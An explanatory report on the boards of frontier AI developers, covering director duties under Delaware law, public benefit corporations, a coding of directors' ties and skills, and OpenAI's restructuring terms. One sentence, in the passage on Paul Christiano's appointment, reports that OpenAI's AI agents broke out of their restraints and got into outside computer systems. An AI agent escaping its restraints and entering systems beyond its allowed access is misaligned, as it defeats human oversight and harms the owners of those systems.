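# Who sits on the boards of frontier AI developers, and whether it affects their decisions

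## What does a company board do, and what kinds of expertise can its members bring?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each company has a board of directors, which has legal authority over the company, appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Boards are small and many directors have other jobs, but they can approve, delay or stop decisions about the most capable AI systems. People therefore argue about who should sit on them. Some want more AI safety researchers, and others want more people who have managed dangerous technologies elsewhere. It is an open question whether either change would alter what the companies do.

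### What the board decides and what it leaves to management

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets the basic rules. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter requires every corporation's business to be managed by a board or under its direction. In a company of any size, the board mainly directs, and the chief executive and the rest of the leadership team hire the staff and manage daily business. The board settles long-term plans and hires and fires the top executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

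Delaware law does not specify whether the board or management must make decisions about a particular product. A board may vote on whether to release a new AI model, or it may leave the decision to the chief executive and hear about it afterwards.

Unless a company's rules require more, a majority of directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can make a decision. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can bind the company. With so few votes needed, replacing one or two directors could plausibly change the outcome of a close vote. A charter can also give some directors more than one vote each.

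Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees. A board can give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of the board's powers, except over the bylaws and most matters that legally require a stockholder vote. The committee can then make binding decisions within its remit. US law has required listed companies to have an audit committee since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and financial firms often add a dedicated risk committee, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model release, is also a board committee.

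### Why directors depend on the people they oversee

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that companies need a strong board because no other body oversees senior management, and managers without oversight can chase short-term performance and ignore risks. But directors learn about the company mostly from those same managers. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that many directors work part-time and rely on information from management, so they need an independent ally inside the company, such as its internal audit team. The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although Delaware expects them to read such reports critically.

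A board can be misinformed even if managers don't lie. Schuett and colleagues list ways a company can bias the information it passes on, deliberately or not: it can leave out, overemphasize or misrepresent facts, send information late, or bury it in long documents. They were writing about advisory boards, but directors get their papers from the same people within the company.

A Delaware case about an ice cream maker suggests how little a board may hear about a serious safety problem. Blue Bell Creameries recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak in which three people died, and a stockholder sued the directors. According to the complaint, as Strine (2019) recounts it in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the company had ten positive listeria tests in 2014, and the minutes of that year's board meetings mention none of them. The directors did hear that an outside sanitation audit had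 gone well. They first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after a limited recall had begun. These were allegations, and the Delaware Supreme Court decided only that the suit could go ahead.

Blue Bell had knowledgeable people on its board, which suggests that appointing them is not enough. The chief executive, Paul Kruse, also chaired the board from 2014, and federal inspectors had reported earlier sanitation faults to him personally, but the board as a whole did not learn what he knew. The directors of an AI developer are in a similar position with safety tests, which they will normally see as a summary written by staff. A director who knows the field may spot what the summary leaves out, but her expertise may not help much if nobody mentions the tests at all.

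### Directors' duties and the public benefit corporation

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders, not for themselves. The duty of oversight, which Delaware courts treat as part of loyalty, requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention.

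Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under the "business judgment rule", judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without conflicts of interest, even if it turns out badly. On the duty of care, they generally step in only for gross negligence. Oversight claims are even harder to win. The Blue Bell suit survived because the complaint described a board with no system for hearing about food safety. Strine contrasts it with a suit over General Motors that a court dismissed even though customers had died.

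Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. In an ordinary company, directors may consider employees, customers or the public only as far as this serves the stockholders, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

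A July 2026 ruling clarified how much freedom this gives directors. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would let them turn old debt into shares and raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. The two directors one lender had placed on the board did not vote, though one of them objected to putting the deal to the stockholders. A committee of three disinterested directors approved the deal over written objections from holders of more than half the stock.

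In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) ruled against the stockholders who sued, holding that directors of a PBC have no overriding duty to get the best price when control of the company changes hands. Their balancing decision stands if they were informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. The plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price. They did not allege that the committee was uninformed about the public benefit or the other people affected, and Cooley reads the ruling as requiring a plaintiff to do so. Cook left open whether a court might examine such a sale more closely in another case.

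Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, listing would lower the threshold from $10 billion to $2 million, which would let far more stockholders sue but still not the public. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. This slightly understates the duty, since the statute uses the word "shall". In practice, though, the safe harbour is so generous that the duty works much like a permission, and what a board does with it depends a good deal on who the directors are.

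### Directors, trustees and advisers

People who are not directors can also have a say in a company's governance. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Anthropic describes their work as choosing directors and advising the board and the company's leadership. The trustees do not vote on the company's business. When it introduced the Trust in 2023, Anthropic said it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI".

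Advisers cannot vote on the company's business or choose the people who do. Many of them sit on what Schuett and colleagues call an ethics board, a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. An ethics board may consist of employees or be a separate body under contract to the company. A contract does not let the ethics board force the company to comply, because the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and those powers concern content on Facebook and Instagram.

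Two failed advisory boards show how weak an adviser's position can be. Google shut down an eight-member advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Directors are in a stronger position because they can dismiss management, which cannot remove them in this way.

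A group called a board may not be a board of directors. The AI company G42 has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of four company officers: the top lawyer, the manager in charge of technology risk, and the two most senior people working on responsible AI. None of them sits on it as a director, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave G42 half marks for having people who can advise and challenge management.

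Schuett and colleagues also set out options for who should sit on an ethics board, and much of this carries over to directors. A company can appoint the first members itself or leave the choice to a formation committee. Members can leave when their term ends, resign (sometimes in protest), or be removed, though the three think it should never be possible to remove members merely for a decision they made. When choosing members, a company should at least consider expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception. Most ethics boards would benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. Senior people can more easily get information and make executives listen, which matters most on a board that can only advise, but they are harder to recruit. A "celebrity" member adds glamour that the company can use for publicity, while a very controversial one may put off other candidates.

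### A director's ties and a director's skills

Directors differ in their ties to the company and in their expertise, and arguments about boards often confuse the two. An inside director is an executive, founder or employee of the company. An outside director does not work there, but may represent an investor. An independent director is an outside director who has no material tie to the company or its management under a stated legal or stock-exchange test. Any of these directors may have internal expertise, external expertise, or both. Internal expertise is knowledge of the company's own models, staff and operations gained by working there, and external expertise is professional knowledge from elsewhere.

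W.J. Rankin, for example, was Blue Bell's chief financial officer until he retired in 2014, and he stayed on the board afterwards. He no longer worked for the company, so he was an outside director, but he had decades of internal expertise. The court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue Paul Kruse, whose father had hired and promoted Rankin, even though Rankin had once voted differently from Kruse on whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive. Suing a friend is harder than outvoting him, so a director may be independent enough for one decision and not for another.

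Strategic communication, meaning experience in managing a company's relations with governments, the media and the public, is a skill that directors can have whatever their ties to the company. It is particularly easy to mistake for a kind of tie because it sounds like something a company brings in from outside. A developer's own head of public affairs would have this skill and would be an inside director if she joined the board, while a former press secretary to a prime minister could have it without any connection to the company. The skill also differs from fame, since many famous people have never managed anyone's public relations. The glamour that Schuett and colleagues mention lies in how the public regards a person.

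### The coding rule

To compare boards, this report gives each director one code for ties and up to two for skills. The code for ties is "inside", "investor-affiliated" or "independent", whichever fits first in that order. A partner in a fund that has invested in the company is therefore investor-affiliated even if the company also calls her independent. "Independent" requires a finding under a named test. An outside director with neither an investor role nor such a finding is coded "outside".

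The skill codes depend on a person's main past jobs. Degrees, opinions and reputation do not count.

| Skill code | Main past work that earns it |
|---|---|
| AI safety research | Studying how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it |
| Other technical work | Other science or engineering, including building AI models |
| Risk management | Identifying, estimating and limiting possible harms, and deciding which risks are acceptable |
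| Corporate governance or law | Legal practice, or specialist work on how companies govern themselves |
| Finance | Investing, banking or running a company's finances |
| Government or security | Public office, the armed forces, intelligence or other security work |
| Strategic communication | Managing relations with governments, the media and the public |
| Running another company or institution | Serving as chief executive or the equivalent elsewhere |

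Anthropic's directors have several different relation codes. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated on 18 May 2026, lists the executives Dario and Daniela Amodei (inside); Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital (investor-affiliated); and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

Narasimhan is a useful example of how the coding works. He is coded "outside" because the trustees appointed him and he neither works for Anthropic nor, apparently, represents an investor. He would be coded "independent" if a stock-exchange filing included a finding that he was independent. Anthropic describes him as a physician-scientist as well as a chief executive, so his skill codes are "running another company or institution" and "other technical work". The second code is debatable. In the same announcement, Daniela Amodei stressed that he had overseen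 the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and much of that work consists of deciding which risks to patients are acceptable. He does not get the code for risk management because it was only part of his jobs. Someone who gave the drug approvals more weight would give him that code, which would noticeably increase the apparent risk-management experience of such a small board.

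## Who sits on the boards of the leading AI developers?

Most outside directors of the leading AI developers have run or financed other companies. A few have done AI safety research. No director at OpenAI or Anthropic has made a career of managing relations with governments, the press or the public. The boards' membership changed several times in 2026, so any list of directors needs a date.

### OpenAI

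OpenAI has two boards, and most of their members are the same people. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors:

- Bret Taylor, the chair, a software engineer and former co-chief executive of Salesforce
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who earlier ran the start-up investor Y Combinator
- Adam D'Angelo, founder of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former technology chief of Facebook
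- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a cancer doctor who led drug development at Genentech and then ran the Gates Foundation
- Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to make AI models withstand attacks
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who led the National Security Agency
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, founding partner of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners and a senior manager at BlackRock
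- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony

*OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024), a slide by an outside website, shows that five of the eight were already on the board in March 2024. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart, were also members then but had left by June 2026. When Ogunlesi joined, OpenAI said he brought expertise in corporate finance, infrastructure investment and global market strategy, which are useful to a company that needs enormous data centers.

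OpenAI then added three people in less than two months. On 21 July 2026 it named two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Vélez founded Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 135 million customers, after working in investment banking and as a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Vince runs BNY, an American bank, and previously spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included treasurer and chief risk officer.

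The OpenAI Foundation said it valued the two men's experience leading global institutions and using technology to widen access to financial services. Taylor added that this experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Vince's time as chief risk officer is mentioned only in the biography at the end of the announcement, so it may not have been a main reason for choosing him.

Dina (2026) offers another explanation in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. OpenAI was considering a share listing as early as 2027, and Dina thinks it wanted directors whom Wall Street would trust. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, but it is plausible because both men run listed companies and know what investors and regulators expect.

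The third newcomer, Paul Christiano, is an AI safety researcher. He announced his appointment to the Foundation's board on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. After leaving OpenAI he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then went to work for the US government, evaluating advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

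Christiano kept his government job as a senior technical adviser. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself in that job from everything that concerns OpenAI, and from all model evaluations. He also joins OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs.

Taylor said that Christiano's technical judgment and his experience of safety and standards work in government would strengthen the board's oversight. The Foundation also said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", which is an unusual thing for a company to say about a new director. Christiano fits that description, as he had just written that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes that the appointment came while OpenAI was under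 scrutiny because its AI agents had broken out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems.

After these appointments, the Foundation had eleven directors and OpenAI Group had nine. The difference is Kolter and Christiano, who attend the Group's board as non-voting observers. OpenAI had promised in October 2025 that within a year a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment seems to keep that promise, and no Group director lost their vote as a result.

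### Anthropic

Anthropic's board is smaller. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven seats and six members as of 7 October 2026. Two of the members, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company as chief executive and president. Both came from OpenAI, where Dario worked on AI safety before leading research and Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. Daniela had earlier managed risk teams at the payments company Stripe. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, holds the seat that the investors elect.

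The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed the other three members, including Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix and ran it for more than 25 years. In Anthropic's announcement of the appointment, the Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to tackling the problems AI may cause for society. Hastings has also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft.

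Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. He has also worked on several presidential transitions and written a book about them. Daniela Amodei cited his record at "the intersection of technology, public service, and governance" as the reason for his appointment. Anthropic (2026) did not say who had appointed him, but loops infers that it was the Trust, because the other seats were accounted for.

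Vas Narasimhan of Novartis joined Anthropic's board between February and May 2026. In Anthropic's announcement, Daniela Amodei compared his work on new medicines with getting powerful AI to people "safely and at scale". Shah praised him for handling breakthrough science responsibly. Anthropic came closer to saying that it wanted someone who had managed a dangerous technology than it did with any other new director that year.

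Jay Kreps, who co-founded the data-software company Confluent, left in May after two years. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. With his departure, the board lost an engineer and, for the time being, its trust-appointed majority. The Trust had chosen four of the seven directors when Narasimhan joined, but only three of the six who remained after Kreps left. Under the charter in force that October, the chief executive could break a tie, so the Trust's appointees could lose a vote even if all three voted together.

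Anthropic does not seem to have filled the seat before its shares began trading on 19 November. Its *Announcements* for 26 October to 10 November include no new director. The listing was the largest ever. It raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the opening price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

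Anthropic's listing seems to have changed stockholders' voting power more than the board's membership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, names Daniela Amodei as the board's chair. It also describes a new share that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. This makes Anthropic a controlled company, which Nasdaq exempts from some of its board independence rules.

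### Anthropic's trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had four trustees on 21 October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defense and foreign policy. Ben Bernanke and Chris Stubbs joined during 2026.

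Bernanke, who joined in July, was an academic economist for more than two decades and then chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the global financial crisis. His research on banks and financial crises won him a Nobel Prize in 2022. Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research, and Daniela Amodei expected him to help it anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies. Shah put more weight on Bernanke's experience leading an important institution through a crisis.

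Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist whose team showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense. Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field, and Shah cited his experience of leading large scientific projects. Stubbs uses AI in his research every day and has written that if a model gives different answers to the same question, other scientists may not be able to reproduce a result.

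One seat was still open. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic had not announced a successor by 10 November.

The share-sale document describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees' careers cover the last three fields, but none of them has worked mainly on AI safety. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the five original trustees in 2023 but left the following year to work for the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers fit that description, but this doesn't show that they neglect safety, because they can take advice from experts and appoint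 a safety researcher to the board. By November 2026 they had not appointed one, though they had a vacant seat to fill.

### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The big listed technology companies hold elections for the whole board every year, so the following lists may have changed since the dates given.

Alphabet's stockholders elected ten directors in June 2025. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were the three insiders. John Hennessy, the chair, is a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University. The others were Frances Arnold, a Nobel-winning chemical engineer; Marty Chávez, a former finance chief of Goldman Sachs; Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve who later ran the pension company TIAA; Robin Washington, a former finance chief of the drug company Gilead; and two early investors in Google, John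 Doerr and Ram Shriram.

Meta's board had fifteen members after its election in May 2025. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the only insider. Six members ran other companies: Patrick Collison (Stripe), John Elkann (the investment company Exor), Drew Houston (Dropbox), Hock Tan (the chipmaker Broadcom), Dana White (the fighting league UFC) and Tony Xu (the delivery company DoorDash). Marc Andreessen, John Arnold and Charlie Songhurst were investors. Peggy Alford came from PayPal and Tracey Travis from the cosmetics company Estée Lauder.

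Three more had held senior government posts. Robert Kimmitt had been an ambassador and deputy Treasury secretary, Nancy Killefer an assistant Treasury secretary, and Dina Powell McCormick a deputy national security adviser. Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and became Meta's president the next month.

Microsoft's shareholders elected twelve directors in December 2024. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was the only insider. Four had led large companies: Catherine MacGregor (the energy company Engie), Carlos Rodriguez (the payroll company ADP), Charles Scharf (the bank Wells Fargo) and Emma Walmsley (the drug company GSK). Hugh Johnston, Teri List and Mark Mason had been finance chiefs. The rest were Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Sandra Peterson, a private-equity partner and former health-care executive; John Stanton, who built mobile-phone companies; and Penny Pritzker,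 a former US commerce secretary.

| Company and date | Directors | Inside | AI safety research | Risk management, strict | Strategic communication, strict | Strategic communication, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2025 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta, May 2025 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strict counts follow the coding rule, while the broad count for strategic communication also includes anyone who has held a senior government or diplomatic post. None of these 37 people had made a career of studying AI safety. This is less surprising given that AI was only one of these companies' businesses. Microsoft's directors, for example, also oversee office software and video games.

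SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, and Gwynne Shotwell, its president, were directors in the years before the listing. Several outside directors in that period came from investors, including Antonio Gracias of Valor Equity Partners and Luke Nosek of Gigafund.

Private developers usually disclose much less. Mistral, the leading French developer, publishes little about who governs it, though it announced in September 2025 that the chip-equipment maker ASML would take an advisory seat on its strategic committee. In China, disclosure depends mostly on whether a company is listed. Alibaba and Tencent publish their directors' names and biographies, and Zhipu and MiniMax began to do so when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, was still private then and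 had published no comparable list.

### The codes for OpenAI and Anthropic

The codes for OpenAI reflect appointments made up to 9 September 2026. The codes for Anthropic's directors date from 7 October. Its trustees are coded the same way for comparison, and their codes date from 21 October.

| Person | Body | Tie | Skill codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, both boards | Inside | Running another company |
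| Bret Taylor | OpenAI, both boards | Outside | Running another company; other technical work |
| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI, both boards | Outside | Running another company; other technical work |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | OpenAI, both boards | Outside | Running another institution; other technical work |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI, both boards | Outside | Government or security |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | OpenAI, both boards | Outside | Finance; running another company |
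| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI, both boards | Outside | Corporate governance or law |
| David Vélez | OpenAI, both boards | Outside | Running another company; finance |
| Robin Vince | OpenAI, both boards | Outside | Running another company; risk management |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation only | Outside | AI safety research; other technical work |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation only | Outside | AI safety research; government or security |
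| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Inside | AI safety research; other technical work |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | Inside | Risk management |
| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic | Investor-affiliated | Finance |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic | Outside | Running another company |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic | Outside | Finance; government or security |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic | Outside | Running another company; other technical work |
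| Neil Buddy Shah | LTBT | Outside | Running another institution |
| Richard Fontaine | LTBT | Outside | Running another institution; government or security |
| Ben Bernanke | LTBT | Outside | Government or security |
| Chris Stubbs | LTBT | Outside | Other technical work |

OpenAI calls all its directors except Altman independent, but *Our structure* does not state the criteria for independence, so they are coded "outside", as are Anthropic's trust-appointed directors. Ogunlesi would be recoded as investor-affiliated if a fund he helps run held OpenAI stock.

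Some of the skill codes are also debatable. Vince has worked in finance all his life, but he has no finance code because each director can have only two codes. Bernanke gets no code for his decades as an economist because none covers economics. Dario Amodei's code for safety research is based on work he did before he became a chief executive.

| Code | OpenAI Foundation (11) | OpenAI Group (9) | Anthropic (6) | LTBT (4) |
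|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Investor-affiliated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside | 10 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Independent under a named test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety research | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other technical work | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk management, strict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corporate governance or law | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Government or security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
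| Strategic communication, strict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic communication, broad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running another company or institution | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

### Which skills are common, rare or missing

The most common experience among the 17 directors of OpenAI and Anthropic is running another organisation. Nine have done so, including seven of the nine who can vote at OpenAI Group. Six of the 17 have done technical work outside AI safety, two of them (Desmond-Hellmann and Narasimhan) in medicine.

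AI safety researchers are rarer. OpenAI has two, but neither votes on the board of the company that builds and sells its models, so they have to act through the Foundation and its safety committee. Anthropic's only director with this background is its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose decisions the board is supposed to oversee. If he tells the board that a model is safe enough to release, none of the outside directors can draw on a career in the field to question him. Of the five directors who joined the two companies in 2026, only Christiano is a safety researcher.

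Risk management depends on one person at each company. Vince was a bank's chief risk officer and Daniela Amodei managed risk at a payments company, so both learned it in finance. Banks can estimate losses from long records of loans and frauds, but developers have no such record of AI systems escaping their control. It is unclear how much of a bank's method would apply to AI, although the habit of setting limits in advance and sticking to them probably would.

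A looser definition of experience in managing risk would raise the count from two of the 17 directors to seven. It would add Narasimhan and Desmond-Hellmann, who have both overseen the testing of new drugs; Nakasone, who dealt with threats to national security; and Kolter and Christiano, who study the dangers of AI. By that definition, it would be wrong to say that the boards lack such experience. The strict count supports a narrower point, that hardly anyone on these boards has held a job in which they had to tell colleagues that a profitable plan was too risky.

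Legal expertise is just as scarce. Seligman is the only director of either company who made a career in law or corporate governance, and Cuéllar's departure left the Trust without a lawyer too. Outside counsel can easily fill this gap, so it seems less serious than a shortage of people who understand the models.

Nobody has strategic communication experience under the strict definition. Hastings comes closest because Netflix is a media company, but making and selling films is different from managing relations with the press and governments. Under the broad definition, Nakasone and Liddell qualify, as does Bernanke among the trustees. Christiano doesn't, because his government post is technical. The experience of those who qualify is a weak substitute for work in strategic communication. Bernanke did have to choose his public words carefully as Federal Reserve chair, but Nakasone, a general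 who ran an intelligence agency, spent much of his career keeping things out of the news.

Both companies have this expertise, but in management. Cuéllar now handles Anthropic's global affairs, and in November 2026 OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, a veteran of technology and political communications, to run its corporate affairs (Hsiao, 2026, *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs*). The boards can ask such people for advice, but these advisers report to the executives whom the boards oversee.

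## Who chooses the directors, and what rules limit the choice?

Founders or other directors choose most of the directors of the leading AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, and the Foundation's directors fill vacancies on their own board. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three. Founders also control elections at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. The rules that limit these choices mostly concern a candidate's ties to the company, and almost none concern what the candidate knows.

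### Appointments at OpenAI

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from a special type of share called Class N. While the Foundation holds it, only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, and it can also remove them.

OpenAI agreed to this in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because both supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The California Attorney General (2025) put OpenAI's promises into a signed memorandum, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar set. The two states' terms for the boards are as follows:

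- A majority of the Group's directors must be independent.
- Only independent directors may sit on the Group's committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance.
- The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must be a Foundation director who is not on the Group's board. The chair may still attend all the Group's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
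- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also be off the Group's board.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each.

OpenAI's test of independence is loose. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The Group's own board decides whether a director passes. Nasdaq also leaves the general judgment to the board, but it adds numerical limits, which OpenAI's promise lacks. For example, Nasdaq rules out anyone the company paid more than $120,000 in a single year during the past three years for work other than board service.

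In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a former OpenAI employee and three legal and policy advocates objected to this. They were concerned that OpenAI already called some directors independent despite their ties to it through other businesses. The requirement for a majority is also easy to meet, since OpenAI regards eight of the nine Group directors as independent and only five are needed.

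Other stockholders can't appoint directors, but they can remove some of them. According to Not For Private Gain, the Group's stockholders can dismiss up to one-third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, which is three people on a board of nine. The Foundation held 26% of the shares in October 2025, so if it opposed a dismissal, holders of roughly 90% of the other shares would have had to support it. Investors are unlikely to manage that often, though it will get easier if new share sales reduce the Foundation's percentage.

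The Foundation could also give up its sole right to appoint directors, but it would have to tell California 21 days before agreeing to do so, which would give the attorney general time to object.

### Did OpenAI meet the one-year deadline?

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, so it had until 28 October 2026 to have two Foundation directors who were not on the Group's board. It seems to have met this requirement on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, as a director of the Foundation but not the Group.

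Delaware asked for two such directors, including the chair, and Christiano clearly counts. California's wording is less clear, because it asked for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. "Current" more naturally means that the person must be a director when the deadline arrives, which would include Christiano. The aim was to have two people outside the Group's board, and their joining dates matter little to that aim. If "current" instead means someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and everyone still there from that time, apart from Kolter, sat on both boards.

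OpenAI could have kept its promise by taking an existing director off the Group's board, but that would have added no new expertise. Not For Private Gain had urged it to appoint someone new with relevant expertise instead. The Foundation no longer manages the whole business. Its main power is now over safety and security, and OpenAI had not chosen the existing directors for that role. Christiano's appointment, which neither state had required, is close to what Not For Private Gain had urged.

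The drawback is that the two boards still overlap almost as much as before. In June 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board, and after the summer's appointments, nine of eleven did.

### Can nearly identical boards check each other?

The Foundation can dismiss the Group's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board and would be voting on themselves. If all eleven took part, a majority would be six, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four of the other nine. Not For Private Gain argues that if those nine are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's control is "effectively meaningless". That control might even protect the directors from large investors such as Microsoft, since those investors can't appoint replacements.

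The states' agreements require the Group's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A person who sits on both boards therefore has the same legal goal on each when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The two roles can still conflict on other matters, such as lobbying or whether to replace the chief executive.

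The attorneys general can also go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, a safeguard that an ordinary public benefit corporation lacks. The yearly training is a weaker safeguard, partly because the Group's own chief compliance officer helps give it.

One advantage of overlap is that a Foundation director who also sits on the Group's board hears much more about the business than one who doesn't. Kolter and Christiano don't sit on it, but they can make up for this by observing its meetings.

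Separating the boards completely would not remove every conflict either, because directors who sat only on the Foundation's board would still know how much money it stood to gain. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it will receive more shares if the Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution.

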